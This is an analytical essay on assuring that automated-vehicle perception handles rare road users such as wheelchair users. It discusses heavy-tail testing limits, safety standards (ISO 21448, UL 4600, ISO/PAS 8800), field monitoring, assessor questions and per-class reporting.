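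A few studies apply related ideas to driving data. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues treat categories of traffic scenario as the coupons in the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to get every kind of coupon at least once. The approach comes from Hauer and colleagues, who tried it on artificial datasets in 2019.

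Roßberg and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They extracted three-second scenarios, 9,841 of them for training, and had a neural network group them into categories. They then added a hypothetical unobserved category with a chosen probability and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenarios were enough in 95% of the simulations.

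| Categories in use | Imaginary category is 0.1% of scenarios | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

When the imaginary category is by far the rarest, the number of scenarios needed is close to 3 divided by that category's probability. This is the same calculation as for driving hours, with scenarios in place of hours. When known categories are rarer, they determine the number. It probably rises from 3,853 to 29,986 because the larger set has at least one category with a single scenario. Such a category has a probability of about 0.01%, so drawing it with 95% confidence takes about 29,500 draws.

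With 64 categories, the training data are large enough to count as complete for anything that makes up at least 0.1% of scenarios, but with 128 they are too small. A developer could therefore pass the test by using broader categories. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives an extreme example in which a database with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, can achieve full coverage on one of the paper's measures.

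The study is also a poor test for rare objects. Its scenarios contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a donkey could appear only through changes in how those vehicles move. The network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it never reports a scenario as new. The team also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right about equally frequent, so the category frequencies differ from those on the road.

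*Coverage Metrics* distinguishes whether the recorded data contain all the relevant details of the ODD from whether the scenarios extracted from those data describe all the relevant details in them. A single completeness score can conflate the two. If a company's cameras filmed a donkey that nobody labelled, the company can add the missing scenario by reviewing its recordings. If no donkey was ever in view, it has to drive more or find another source.

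Outside driving, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate from conditions that a machine-learning system has never seen to those it has seen too rarely to handle reliably. This extension suits rare object classes, since recordings of five wheelchair users are not much more useful than none. According to the paper, researchers have seldom explicitly connected estimates of unseen events to the risk of deploying such systems.

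### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman's main argument against relying on test drives is that the remaining conditions may be extremely numerous and individually very rare, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. His 2018 slides compare two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles and then complete a billion miles of testing.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
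|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with each kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all once |
| Distance per surprise after fixing every kind seen | Almost unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

The engineers do about ten times as much repair work on the second vehicle but improve it by only 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that such a heavy-tailed distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. Koopman and Wagner apply this to ISO 21448, arguing that if triggering conditions have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might cost more than any developer could pay.

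Fixing every surprise on the list would not show that a system can handle scenarios missing from it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply the "pesticide paradox" from software testing. When engineers repair a system until it passes a set of tests, they remove only the bugs those tests can find, and the system may still fail on scenes that differ very slightly from the tested ones.

In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that a surprise need not involve an unusual object. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole involve the same ordinary elements, but the car should stop and then drive on in the first case and wait in the second. He also doubts that retraining always fixes a known problem, citing a March 2026 *Wired* report on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop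 for school buses.

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, supports part of this argument in *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*. The paper uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more data yields smaller returns when the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail. Mobileye conjectures that deep neural networks do even worse than the model suggests.

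The 100,000 surprises are an assumption, and the slide that introduces the heavy tail has a question mark after the term. But a developer can check which of the two example vehicles a real one resembles by counting the kinds of surprise that have appeared exactly once. In the second example, there are about 990 such kinds, so the Good–Turing estimate is 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches the rate left after the repairs. In the first example, almost no kind appears only once, and the estimate is close to zero. A company that claims to have no heavy tail should be able to support the claim with these counts.

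Koopman's arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If training on donkeys improves detection of mules and ponies, one fix removes several kinds, including some that nobody has met. If each of the 1,000 fixes removed 50 kinds, the second vehicle's distance between surprises would double to two million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem* accepts that engineers can generalise from recorded data to whole classes of unusual situations, but says this is unlikely to be enough.

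### Coverage, fleets and fallbacks

Developers who rely on scenario coverage group possible scenes into a finite number of categories and test each category deliberately. They can stage a wheelchair user behind a van instead of driving until they encounter one, which is a reasonable way to reduce the amount of driving required. Koopman's figures describe chance encounters, so they don't apply to these tests.

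However, testing every category doesn't show how much risk remains. Zhao and colleagues find that scenario-based testing still has no rule for when to stop. Even at 100% coverage, the probability of a crash in a random scenario is unknown, because coverage measures which parts of the input space the tests reached, not how often the vehicle will fail in service. Zhao and colleagues note that developers can estimate this probability if they know how frequent scenarios are within and across the categories. Developers don't know these frequencies for scenarios that nobody has listed.

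Zhao and colleagues also show how deliberate testing can direct effort to the wrong failures. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these may improve safety less than fixing a few five-year bugs, which ordinary driving would reveal sooner. This concern is valid for total risk, but a rare failure that always affects the same group of people, such as wheelchair users, can be worth fixing even if the fix barely changes the total.

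Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe another way to find rare scenes, in which companies commonly collect scenarios from large fleets of real and virtual vehicles around the world until almost nothing is new. They consider this resource-intensive and say it is unclear how a company would know it has enough.

A larger fleet helps even in Koopman's second example. A million cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year would cover 100 billion miles in a little over eight years. They would encounter about 63% of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, and fixing all of these would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. That improvement is slow, though, and other road users bear the risk of each first encounter. The calculation also assumes that no new kinds of surprise appear in the meantime.

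The most convincing reply is a fallback that doesn't need to recognise the object. For example, a taxi that brakes for anything solid in its lane doesn't need to recognise a donkey. Rueß and Burton describe an architecture in which a monitor switches from the AI to a simpler, conventionally engineered control channel when the AI proposes an unsafe action. Koopman's slides similarly recommend dividing the system into a "doer", which may use machine learning, and a simple "checker", which is responsible for safety.

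Such a fallback works on surprises nobody has met as well as on those already found. In Koopman's second example, fixing a thousand individual surprises raised the distance between dangerous surprises by only 1%. A fallback that prevented harm in 99% of surprises would raise it from one million to 100 million miles.

The developer would have to support the 99% figure for unfamiliar objects. It could leave some classes out of the detector's training and test whether the taxi still stops for them. Stopping for about 300 such classes without a failure would support 99% at 95% confidence, if those classes resembled the objects that nobody has listed. The developer can't check that resemblance directly, so it should at least include objects of very different sizes, heights and materials.

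The fallback also has to sense the object. Koopman's slides list established ways to validate control software and planning algorithms, but show only question marks beside machine-learning-based parts and describe perception as uniquely difficult to assure. His 2026 essay illustrates the difficulty with a time he saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because the scene seemed odd. The dog was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. A system that only looked for solid obstacles might have driven between the person and the dog.

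Sometimes the right response also depends on what the object is. Stopping for a firefighter is usually safe, but driving around one who is walking backwards is not. Stopping can also cause harm. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a December power outage in San Francisco during which hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled and held up traffic across the city. A fallback that is safe for one taxi may be unsafe if the same event activates it across a whole fleet.

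Many robotaxi companies also let the vehicle request help from a person. Koopman considers this necessary for general robotaxi service at present and lists four requirements: the vehicle must detect when it needs help, the remote assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to act, and the company must keep the assistants' mistakes to an acceptable level. The first requirement is the weak point for rare objects, because a detector that misses one and is confident that the crossing is empty gives the vehicle no reason to request help.

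### Duties after release

Since no argument before release can rule out unlisted scenarios, all three standards extend the work into service. Koopman and Wagner explain why this is unavoidable. Even if a developer has recorded 100 million miles of road data, an event that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being missing from it. The developer can gather much more evidence only by putting vehicles on the road, but needs evidence to justify doing so.

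Under the "positive trust balance" approach, a developer may release a system when practicable tests and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, but must then use data from operation to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The developer should not set unreasonably low initial goals on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase. Koopman and Wagner welcomed the 2019 text's section on field monitoring but wanted a more explicit link between the decision to release a vehicle and the feedback that follows. Under the 2022 version, when a field report reveals a new hazardous scenario, the developer has to judge whether the residual risk is still acceptable.

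UL 4600 connects monitoring to the argument through its indicators. According to slides from Edge Case Research (2020), these show whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives examples of what the company can count at each level of the system: how often the vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, a detector misses objects, or several sensors fail together.

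Suppose the taxi company's safety case assumes that a taxi meets a wheelchair user once in 100,000 hours. If the fleet records 12 such encounters in its first 100,000 hours, the assumption is almost certainly wrong and the company has to reconsider the claims that depend on it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that such measurements can also reveal an edge case nobody considered, because they test whether a claim holds in use rather than looking for causes on a list. For example, engineers investigating a sudden rise in hard braking on one street might find that the cause is a donkey, which they had not thought to look for.

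*Towards an Argument Pattern* discusses whether the chosen indicators cover the safety case well enough and whether the company's response to violations is sufficient to prevent losses. It proposes "meta-SPIs" to measure how well the indicators themselves work, such as a count of incidents that no indicator had warned of. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the main updates in the third edition of UL 4600 include new requirements for the safety case after an incident.

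Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 has the most detailed sequence of steps for an AI system. According to ISO's table of contents, it covers field data collection, evaluation of field risk, countermeasures, retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment. The re-evaluation is periodic, so a developer has to return to the argument even if nothing has gone wrong. But the contents list doesn't give an interval between re-evaluations or a number of incidents after which a vehicle must stop operating.

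Nolte and colleagues are more definite about what should reopen the argument. If evidence shows that a wrong assumption made during development led the developer to underestimate the risk to other road users, the company must re-evaluate the vehicle and distribute the necessary updates. In severe cases, they write, a company with a good safety culture must be able to ground the fleet through this process until it has dealt with the problem. If a wrong assumption about how often donkeys appear had led the developer to underestimate the risk, the company would have to re-evaluate the vehicle even if no taxi had hit a donkey.

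### Why a missed object may leave no record

This monitoring relies mostly on data from the vehicles' own sensors and software. Suppose the taxi passes one metre from a wheelchair user without detecting them. It doesn't brake, so the log shows no hard braking. The software measures the buffer zone only around people it has detected, so it records no violation. If the lidar missed the person too, the log also shows no disagreement between sensors. Unless someone complains or gets hurt, the company's records show an uneventful trip.

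Such misses can make the indicators look better. If the safety case predicts ten wheelchair users and the fleet records five, the detector could have missed the other five, yet the company may conclude that the class is rarer than expected and the risk lower. An unexpectedly low count should therefore prompt an investigation too.

Human review of random recordings does not depend on the detector in this way, but it finds rare misses slowly. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that meets about 50 wheelchair users a year and fails to detect one in ten will have about five misses a year. If people review a random 1% of the footage, they will see one of these misses every 20 years on average.

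The company has a better chance of finding misses if it chooses footage that is more likely to contain them. When the detector first recognises a person at close range, engineers can check the preceding frames to see whether it should have recognised the person earlier. They can also run a larger model, which need not run in real time, over stored video and compare its results with the taxi's object list. Both methods work only if the company has kept the video and some system eventually detects the person.

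Reports from outside the fleet don't have that limitation. Wheelchair users, fire crews and other drivers can report a taxi that failed to slow down, even when its log shows nothing unusual. Most will do so only if they know where. The company will also need to keep raw sensor data long enough to check what happened.

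## What assessors can demand and what developers have shown

Before a taxi company launches its service, an assessor has to decide whether the list of triggering conditions, the targets, the dataset analyses and the test results are good enough. If the assessor accepts "our detector finds 99% of objects" as the answer on perception, they can overlook a rare class, even one the engineers examined carefully earlier.

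### Who signs off under UL 4600

UL 4600 calls for checks by both the company and an independent assessor. According to Mobility Engineering's report on the first edition, the assessor may be an employee, although Koopman encourages developers to use an outside body such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register. The 2022 edition revised the assessment requirements and, according to UL, renamed the "self-audit" a "self-assessment".

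An in-house assessor may understand the detector better than an outside assessor and can see raw data that the company might not share. But an in-house assessor works towards the same launch date as their colleagues and may overlook the same things. For rare objects, an outside assessor who has worked on other vehicles seems safer.

A company that conforms to UL 4600 gets no special certificate and need not announce that it conforms. Once the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Outsiders therefore can't count the companies that conform, or conclude from a company's silence that it doesn't. There would also be no public record of whether the assessor asked about wheelchair users.

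The assessor can insist that the developer consider every prompt element and argue that the risk is acceptable. The developer doesn't have to offer full service everywhere. In the fire scene UL describes, injured people at the building's exits are calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital. A developer may exclude such trips, but it still has to argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk.

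In UL's example, a company can exclude unpaved roads with a map and a geofence, a virtual boundary that the vehicle may not cross. It must also explain how it will quickly find out when a paved road temporarily loses its markings during resurfacing. By analogy, a company that excludes donkeys because there are none on its routes needs a way to find out if a donkey sanctuary opens beside a route.

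However, UL 4600 doesn't cover how much risk society should accept, or ethical questions such as how to compare the severity of different losses. Suppose a safety case states that the taxi misses one wheelchair user in 50, and argues that this is acceptable because such encounters are rare. The assessor can ask for the evidence behind both claims and check them against the company's own criterion, but UL 4600 provides no number that the assessor could use to reject the criterion itself.

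The standard also doesn't cover whether a remote human driver can control the vehicle safely. If the company plans to have someone take over by video link when the vehicle meets an unfamiliar object, the assessor can check that the data reach the operator and that the vehicle obeys the commands. The assessor has to look beyond the standard for evidence that the operator will notice a wheelchair in time.

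### The review before release in ISO 21448

Clause 12 of ISO 21448 takes up about three pages and covers evaluating the safety of the intended functionality and recommending release. In the summary by Betschinske and colleagues, the developer reviews the documents from all the earlier activities and must argue that the function is safe, which is the basis for recommending release. Their summary mentions no independent assessor. Developers can buy an outside assessment, such as the one SGS advertises in *SOTIF Assessment & Certification*.

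Clause 6 of ISO 21448 gives reviewers their best tool for protecting rare classes. When developers first evaluate a hazard, they consider how severe the harm could be and whether people could control the situation, but not how often the situation arises. However rare the situation, they can set a hazardous behaviour aside only if each hazard it might cause is generally controllable or harmless.

Putze and colleagues think ISO 21448's lack of an exposure rating could be seen as a step backwards from ISO 26262, which has one. They have a point about total risk, but the omission helps with rare objects. Under the ISO 26262 rating table, a hazard that is difficult to control and could cause severe but survivable injuries gets safety level C, the second strictest, if the situation is highly probable. As the situation becomes rarer, the rating falls to B, then A, and finally QM (quality management),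 for which ordinary quality procedures suffice. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk in all four cases.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 differ in their hands-off driving example. A car is on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to one. The software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, which the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit something. The ISO 26262 analysis rated the component QM on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is permitted. The ISO 21448 analysis used the same severity and controllability ratings, and because both were above zero, the developer had to assess the residual risk.

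Abbaspour and colleagues then assume that the risk is too high and add a requirement for several independent ways of locating the car. They don't measure how often the error occurs, so the example supports doing the analysis but doesn't show how dangerous such components are in practice. An assessor can still usefully ask which perception components have a QM rating and whether anyone analysed them under ISO 21448 anyway.

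Exposure comes back in when a developer sets a numerical acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 has an informative example about an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The system may do this no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers cover 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 collisions, B is two million kilometres. The developer can add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

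Both inputs are yearly totals, so B is an average over all drivers and roads. The example concerns only needless braking, so a release argument with this calculation alone would not cover people the system fails to detect. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a developer has to repeat the steps for each hazardous behaviour, so the reviewer should find a separate calculation for failing to brake, though it may still average over everyone the vehicle could hit.

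Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who tested the Nvidia driving model with noisy images, outline a release argument that assesses each manoeuvre separately instead of relying on a single average. A manoeuvre passes only if the noise stays within that manoeuvre's own limit and the share of large path errors stays within a set maximum. They link the evidence to the clauses of ISO 21448 on hazards, triggering conditions and acceptance, and the result to Clause 12. Their results suggest that separate limits can also benefit the developer, because a single noise limit was stricter than most manoeuvres needed. The same structure would work with kinds of road user in place of manoeuvres.

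### Claiming conformity with ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 5 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Requirements for conformity", fits on one page. It gives general requirements for anyone who claims conformity, and ISO's introduction also refers to it for how the document tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. An assessor has more to check in the "shall" statements of the later clauses. Hawkins lists many of these statements.

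The developer has to produce a record of the AI system's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where they occur. If the record for a pedestrian detector is empty, either the detector has no insufficiencies or nobody has looked for them. If it lists only rain, fog and glare, the assessor should ask whether the team tested if the detector performs differently for different groups of people.

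Every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, and developers must derive the cases with an appropriate combination of methods from ISO 26262. One method uses equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the system should treat alike, so a few examples can represent the whole group. In conventional software, programmers can often justify a group by showing that its members follow the same path through the code, but this check doesn't work for a neural network. If a team puts standing pedestrians and wheelchair users in one equivalence class, a test with standing pedestrians appears to cover both. Before accepting that the test covers wheelchair users, an assessor can demand evidence that the detector performs equally well on the two groups.

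The developer must also justify why the AI requirements are reasonable, either because they achieve the vehicle team's safety requirements or because they prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies. But it may be unclear where the vehicle team's numbers come from. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that, for Level 3 systems, existing standards don't provide the breakdown from vehicle risk to component targets that ISO/PAS 8800 depends on. An assessor who reviews only the detector could receive a 95% target and have no way to check whether that target is appropriate.

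A claim based on ISO/PAS 8800 alone also has weaker formal status. Older ISO guidance distributed by ANSI, the American standards institute, advises against using a Publicly Available Specification as a stand-alone basis for conformity assessment, because ISO doesn't develop these specifications through its consensus process. The guidance relies on a definition from 2004, and ISO may have changed its advice since. In practice, developers of perception systems need ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as well. A conformity statement should also name the edition, since ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on February 10, 2026.

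### Where an overall score would be enough

The table shows whether each standard requires, recommends or omits a step, and whether a developer could complete that step with only an overall score. "Possibly" means the known wording would allow it, but a strict assessor might not.

| Task | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify rare objects and conditions | Required. Overall score enough? No | Required. No | Required. No |
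| Set a target | Vehicle criterion required; class target absent. Possibly | Criterion for acceptable risk required; class target absent. Possibly | AI safety requirements required; class target absent. Possibly |
| Collect training data | Recommended, in an informative annex. Yes | Argument about incomplete or biased data required; class minimum absent. No | Dataset analysis required; class minimum absent. No |
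| Test | Required for known scenarios. No | Error rates required; breakdown by class absent. Possibly | Required across the input space. No |
| Argue about unknowns | Required. Possibly, with a rate for the whole vehicle | Required. No | Assurance argument required. No |
| Monitor | Required. Possibly, until a new hazard appears | Indicators required; class indicators absent. Possibly | Required. Possibly, until a new risk appears |

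The target row has the most serious gap. A developer can set one number for all objects and then meet every later requirement that refers to the target. The Clause 7 test in ISO 21448 for unreasonable risk to specific road users is a partial safeguard, because an assessor can use it to ask for results on wheelchair users even if the developer's target doesn't mention them.

The testing row differs between the standards. ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate scenarios that contain the triggering conditions they have identified, as Putze and colleagues explain, and an average over ordinary driving can't replace that evaluation. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the input space where the system falls short. The UL 4600 entry is based on the perception clause in the voting draft, which doesn't specify a breakdown of error rates. Other parts of the safety case could still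 require one, for example a prompt element about a particular kind of road user.

Under ISO 21448, the developer is expected to check in service whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. A fleet average could confirm that estimate even if the risk to one group is much higher than predicted. ISO/PAS 8800 is stricter about changes. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to operation. The new approval gives the assessor another chance to ask for the results by class.

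### What developers have made public

Several developers have published a framework for their safety case. Uber's self-driving unit released its Safety Case Framework for free use on July 16, 2019. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* lists publications from 2023 by the robotaxi company Waymo and the trucking company Aurora. A framework sets out the claims that a company intends to support, which is useful to other developers, but a company can publish a complete framework without any test results.

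Gatik, which runs driverless deliveries for companies such as Walmart and Kroger, bases its framework on UL 4600. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) quotes Gatik as saying that the standard suits driverless operation and doesn't require any particular technology. Gatik also inaccurately describes UL 4600 as "dictating a level of safety"; the standard leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. A customer who relied on Gatik's description might think that an assessor had compared the trucks with a fixed risk limit.

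ULSE's description of a safety case would be more useful to someone checking perception. It gives examples of questions a trucking company should answer, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian unexpectedly steps into the road. A safety case for a fleet answers thousands of these questions, and each answer covers the vehicle systems' response, the timing assumptions, the supporting evidence and the remaining risk. An answer in that form for a wheelchair user at dusk would expose a weak detector much faster than an accuracy figure.

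Neither ULSE's article nor Gatik's statement in it includes detection results for any object class or weather condition, so a wheelchair user can't learn from them how well Gatik's trucks detect wheelchairs. Readers can infer little from this about the evidence Gatik has, since the article promotes the standard and companies may show assessors far more than they publish.

### Laws that compare averages

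In the United States, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require safety cases for automated commercial trucks that operate between states. As ULSE describes the bill, the manufacturer would have to argue, with evidence, that the truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. ULSE recommends UL 4600 for building the safety case, but does not describe the bill as requiring conformity to that standard.

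This kind of comparison can hide a rare class, as an accuracy figure can. Suppose human-driven trucks injure 100 people, one of them in a wheelchair, and automated trucks injure 60 people over the same distance, three of them in wheelchairs. The automated trucks cause 40% fewer injuries in total but injure three times as many wheelchair users. The manufacturer could meet the requirement with the totals alone unless the law or the regulator required a separate comparison for wheelchair users. With so few wheelchair users injured, the regulator would also need data from much more driving to be sure that the difference was real.

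Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark, and Hawkins's guide uses a similar one for spotting stop signs in fog. Assessors can apply this benchmark to a particular scene more easily than they can apply a national injury rate, because they can ask whether a careful driver would have seen the person on the crossing. A careful driver almost always recognises someone in a wheelchair, so a detector that often misses wheelchair users would compare badly, even if it rarely encounters them.

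Regulators can also prescribe the test themselves, as the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does for small targets. All manufacturers then face the same minimum, and they can't make up for a failure with a good average elsewhere. But a few passes with one kind of target give little information about the miss rate, and none about kinds of people that the test leaves out.

### Safety cases in research papers

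Research papers describe the methods in more detail than company statements do. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) combine UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving systems. They take the structure of claims and evidence from UL 4600, and risk criteria, validation metrics and several layers of verification from ISO/TS 5083. They argue that manufacturers can use the two together to show that the risk is acceptable and to keep the vehicle safe throughout its life.

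The combination makes sense for perception because UL 4600 doesn't prescribe how to test it. ISO/TS 5083 also has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Even with the combination, gathering enough evidence is still difficult. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft stating that about as much real-world test driving is appropriate for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. They warn that deriving the test distance for higher levels the same way as for Level 2 leads to impractical amounts of driving. An assessor who sees a modest test distance should therefore ask what other evidence makes up for it.

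In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, use a method called Assurance 2.0 to bring objections into the safety case. The developer writes counterarguments, or "defeaters", next to the claims, and must answer each one or explicitly accept it as residual risk.

The taxi company might claim that its detector finds pedestrians reliably, with 99% recall as evidence. A defeater would be that the test set contained only 12 wheelchair users. The company can test with more wheelchair users, show that the lidar stops the taxi anyway, or record the doubt as a risk it accepts, all of which are better than leaving the objection for an assessor to discover.

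Chen and colleagues also divide the safety case into development phases and examine each under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This should help a team notice, for instance, that it forgot to check the annotators' training. But a team can fill in all six headings without mentioning wheelchairs, because the headings describe the development process, not the objects on the road. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 still has trouble with confirmation bias, which here would mean that developers write only the defeaters they can answer.

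Published applications of ISO/PAS 8800 offer less help with rare objects. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies the document, together with ISO 26262, to software that estimates a battery's charge. It leaves out ISO 21448 because that software has no complex sensors. This is reasonable for a battery, but it means the study doesn't cover triggering conditions on the road.

### Flexible arguments or fixed reporting

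Supporters of flexible standards argue that nobody yet knows the best way to build a driverless vehicle. When UL 4600 appeared, Deborah Prince, its project manager at Underwriters Laboratories, stressed that the standard doesn't tell developers to use lidar. Koopman compared it with standards for medical devices such as infusion pumps, where a safety case helps ensure that the manufacturer hasn't overlooked a known hazard. ISO left detailed requirements out of ISO/PAS 8800 for similar reasons.

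Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, had worked on the US government's five-star crash ratings and warned against the appeal of being able to say "I got some stamp". Beuse argued that a safety case is never finished and that its purpose is to make a company justify its main claim honestly. A compulsory table of detection rates could become another stamp, because developers would improve detection of the classes in the table and might neglect the rest.

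New designs also make some fixed metrics hard to apply. Chen and colleagues describe end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from sensor data to driving. Such a system may not produce a list of objects, and without one the developer can't report recall for wheelchair users. A rule requiring that figure would either exclude the design or force the developer to add an output the vehicle doesn't use.

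Betschinske and colleagues distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk that a technology poses to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario, and say that developers must consider both. This distinction supports fixed reporting, because a developer who may choose what to report can satisfy most readers with the macroscopic figure, which is usually the more flattering one. Putze and colleagues also think that automated driving needs a more rigorous risk evaluation than the one suggested in ISO 21448.

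Patel and Jung add a practical reason. They reviewed earlier work on acceptance criteria, hazardous scenarios, perception tests and safety arguments, and found that none of it examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. If researchers who specialise in these arguments haven't checked this, an assessor can't assume that a developer has. A fixed table would at least show which conditions are missing.

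None of these researchers proposes a compulsory table for each class, and their arguments don't establish what one should contain. But the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Koopman thinks companies should be free in how they make a vehicle safe but not "in how you describe that it's safe". A reporting minimum is a rule about description, so it needn't prescribe a sensor, a network or even a pass mark.

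A useful report could contain just three figures for each group of vulnerable road users: the number of separate encounters, the number of failures, and the highest failure rate consistent with those results. If a taxi had no failures in 120 independent encounters with wheelchair users, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 2.5% at 95% confidence. If it had none in 30,000 independent encounters with standing pedestrians, the limit would be 0.01%. Readers would see that the company knows far less about how the taxi handles wheelchair users, although it observed no failures with either group.

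If the table counted failures of the whole vehicle, such as not braking for someone on a crossing, it could also cover end-to-end systems. Developers with a separate detector could add its miss rate. Beuse's worry about stamps would remain, and a committee's list of groups would leave something out. Asking developers to add the classes where their own system does worst would help with both problems. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they should already have that information in their record of known insufficiencies.

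### Questions for a developer with one accuracy figure

An assessor who receives a single figure, such as "99% of objects detected", can ask:

- What did you count: video frames, objects or separate encounters? Did you use the same confidence threshold as the vehicle?
- How did the annotators label wheelchair users, firefighters and animals? Which objects on the road had no label at all?
- How many separate encounters did you test for each group of vulnerable road users, and how many did the detector miss?
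- Under which conditions does the detector perform worst, and where did you report this to the vehicle team?
- Which vehicle-level risk criterion does the 99% come from, and can you show the calculation?
- What does the vehicle do when the detector misses someone? Have you tested this with kinds of object that were not in the training data?
- If a taxi drove past a wheelchair user without detecting them last week, how would you know?
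- What result would make you withdraw the vehicle from service?
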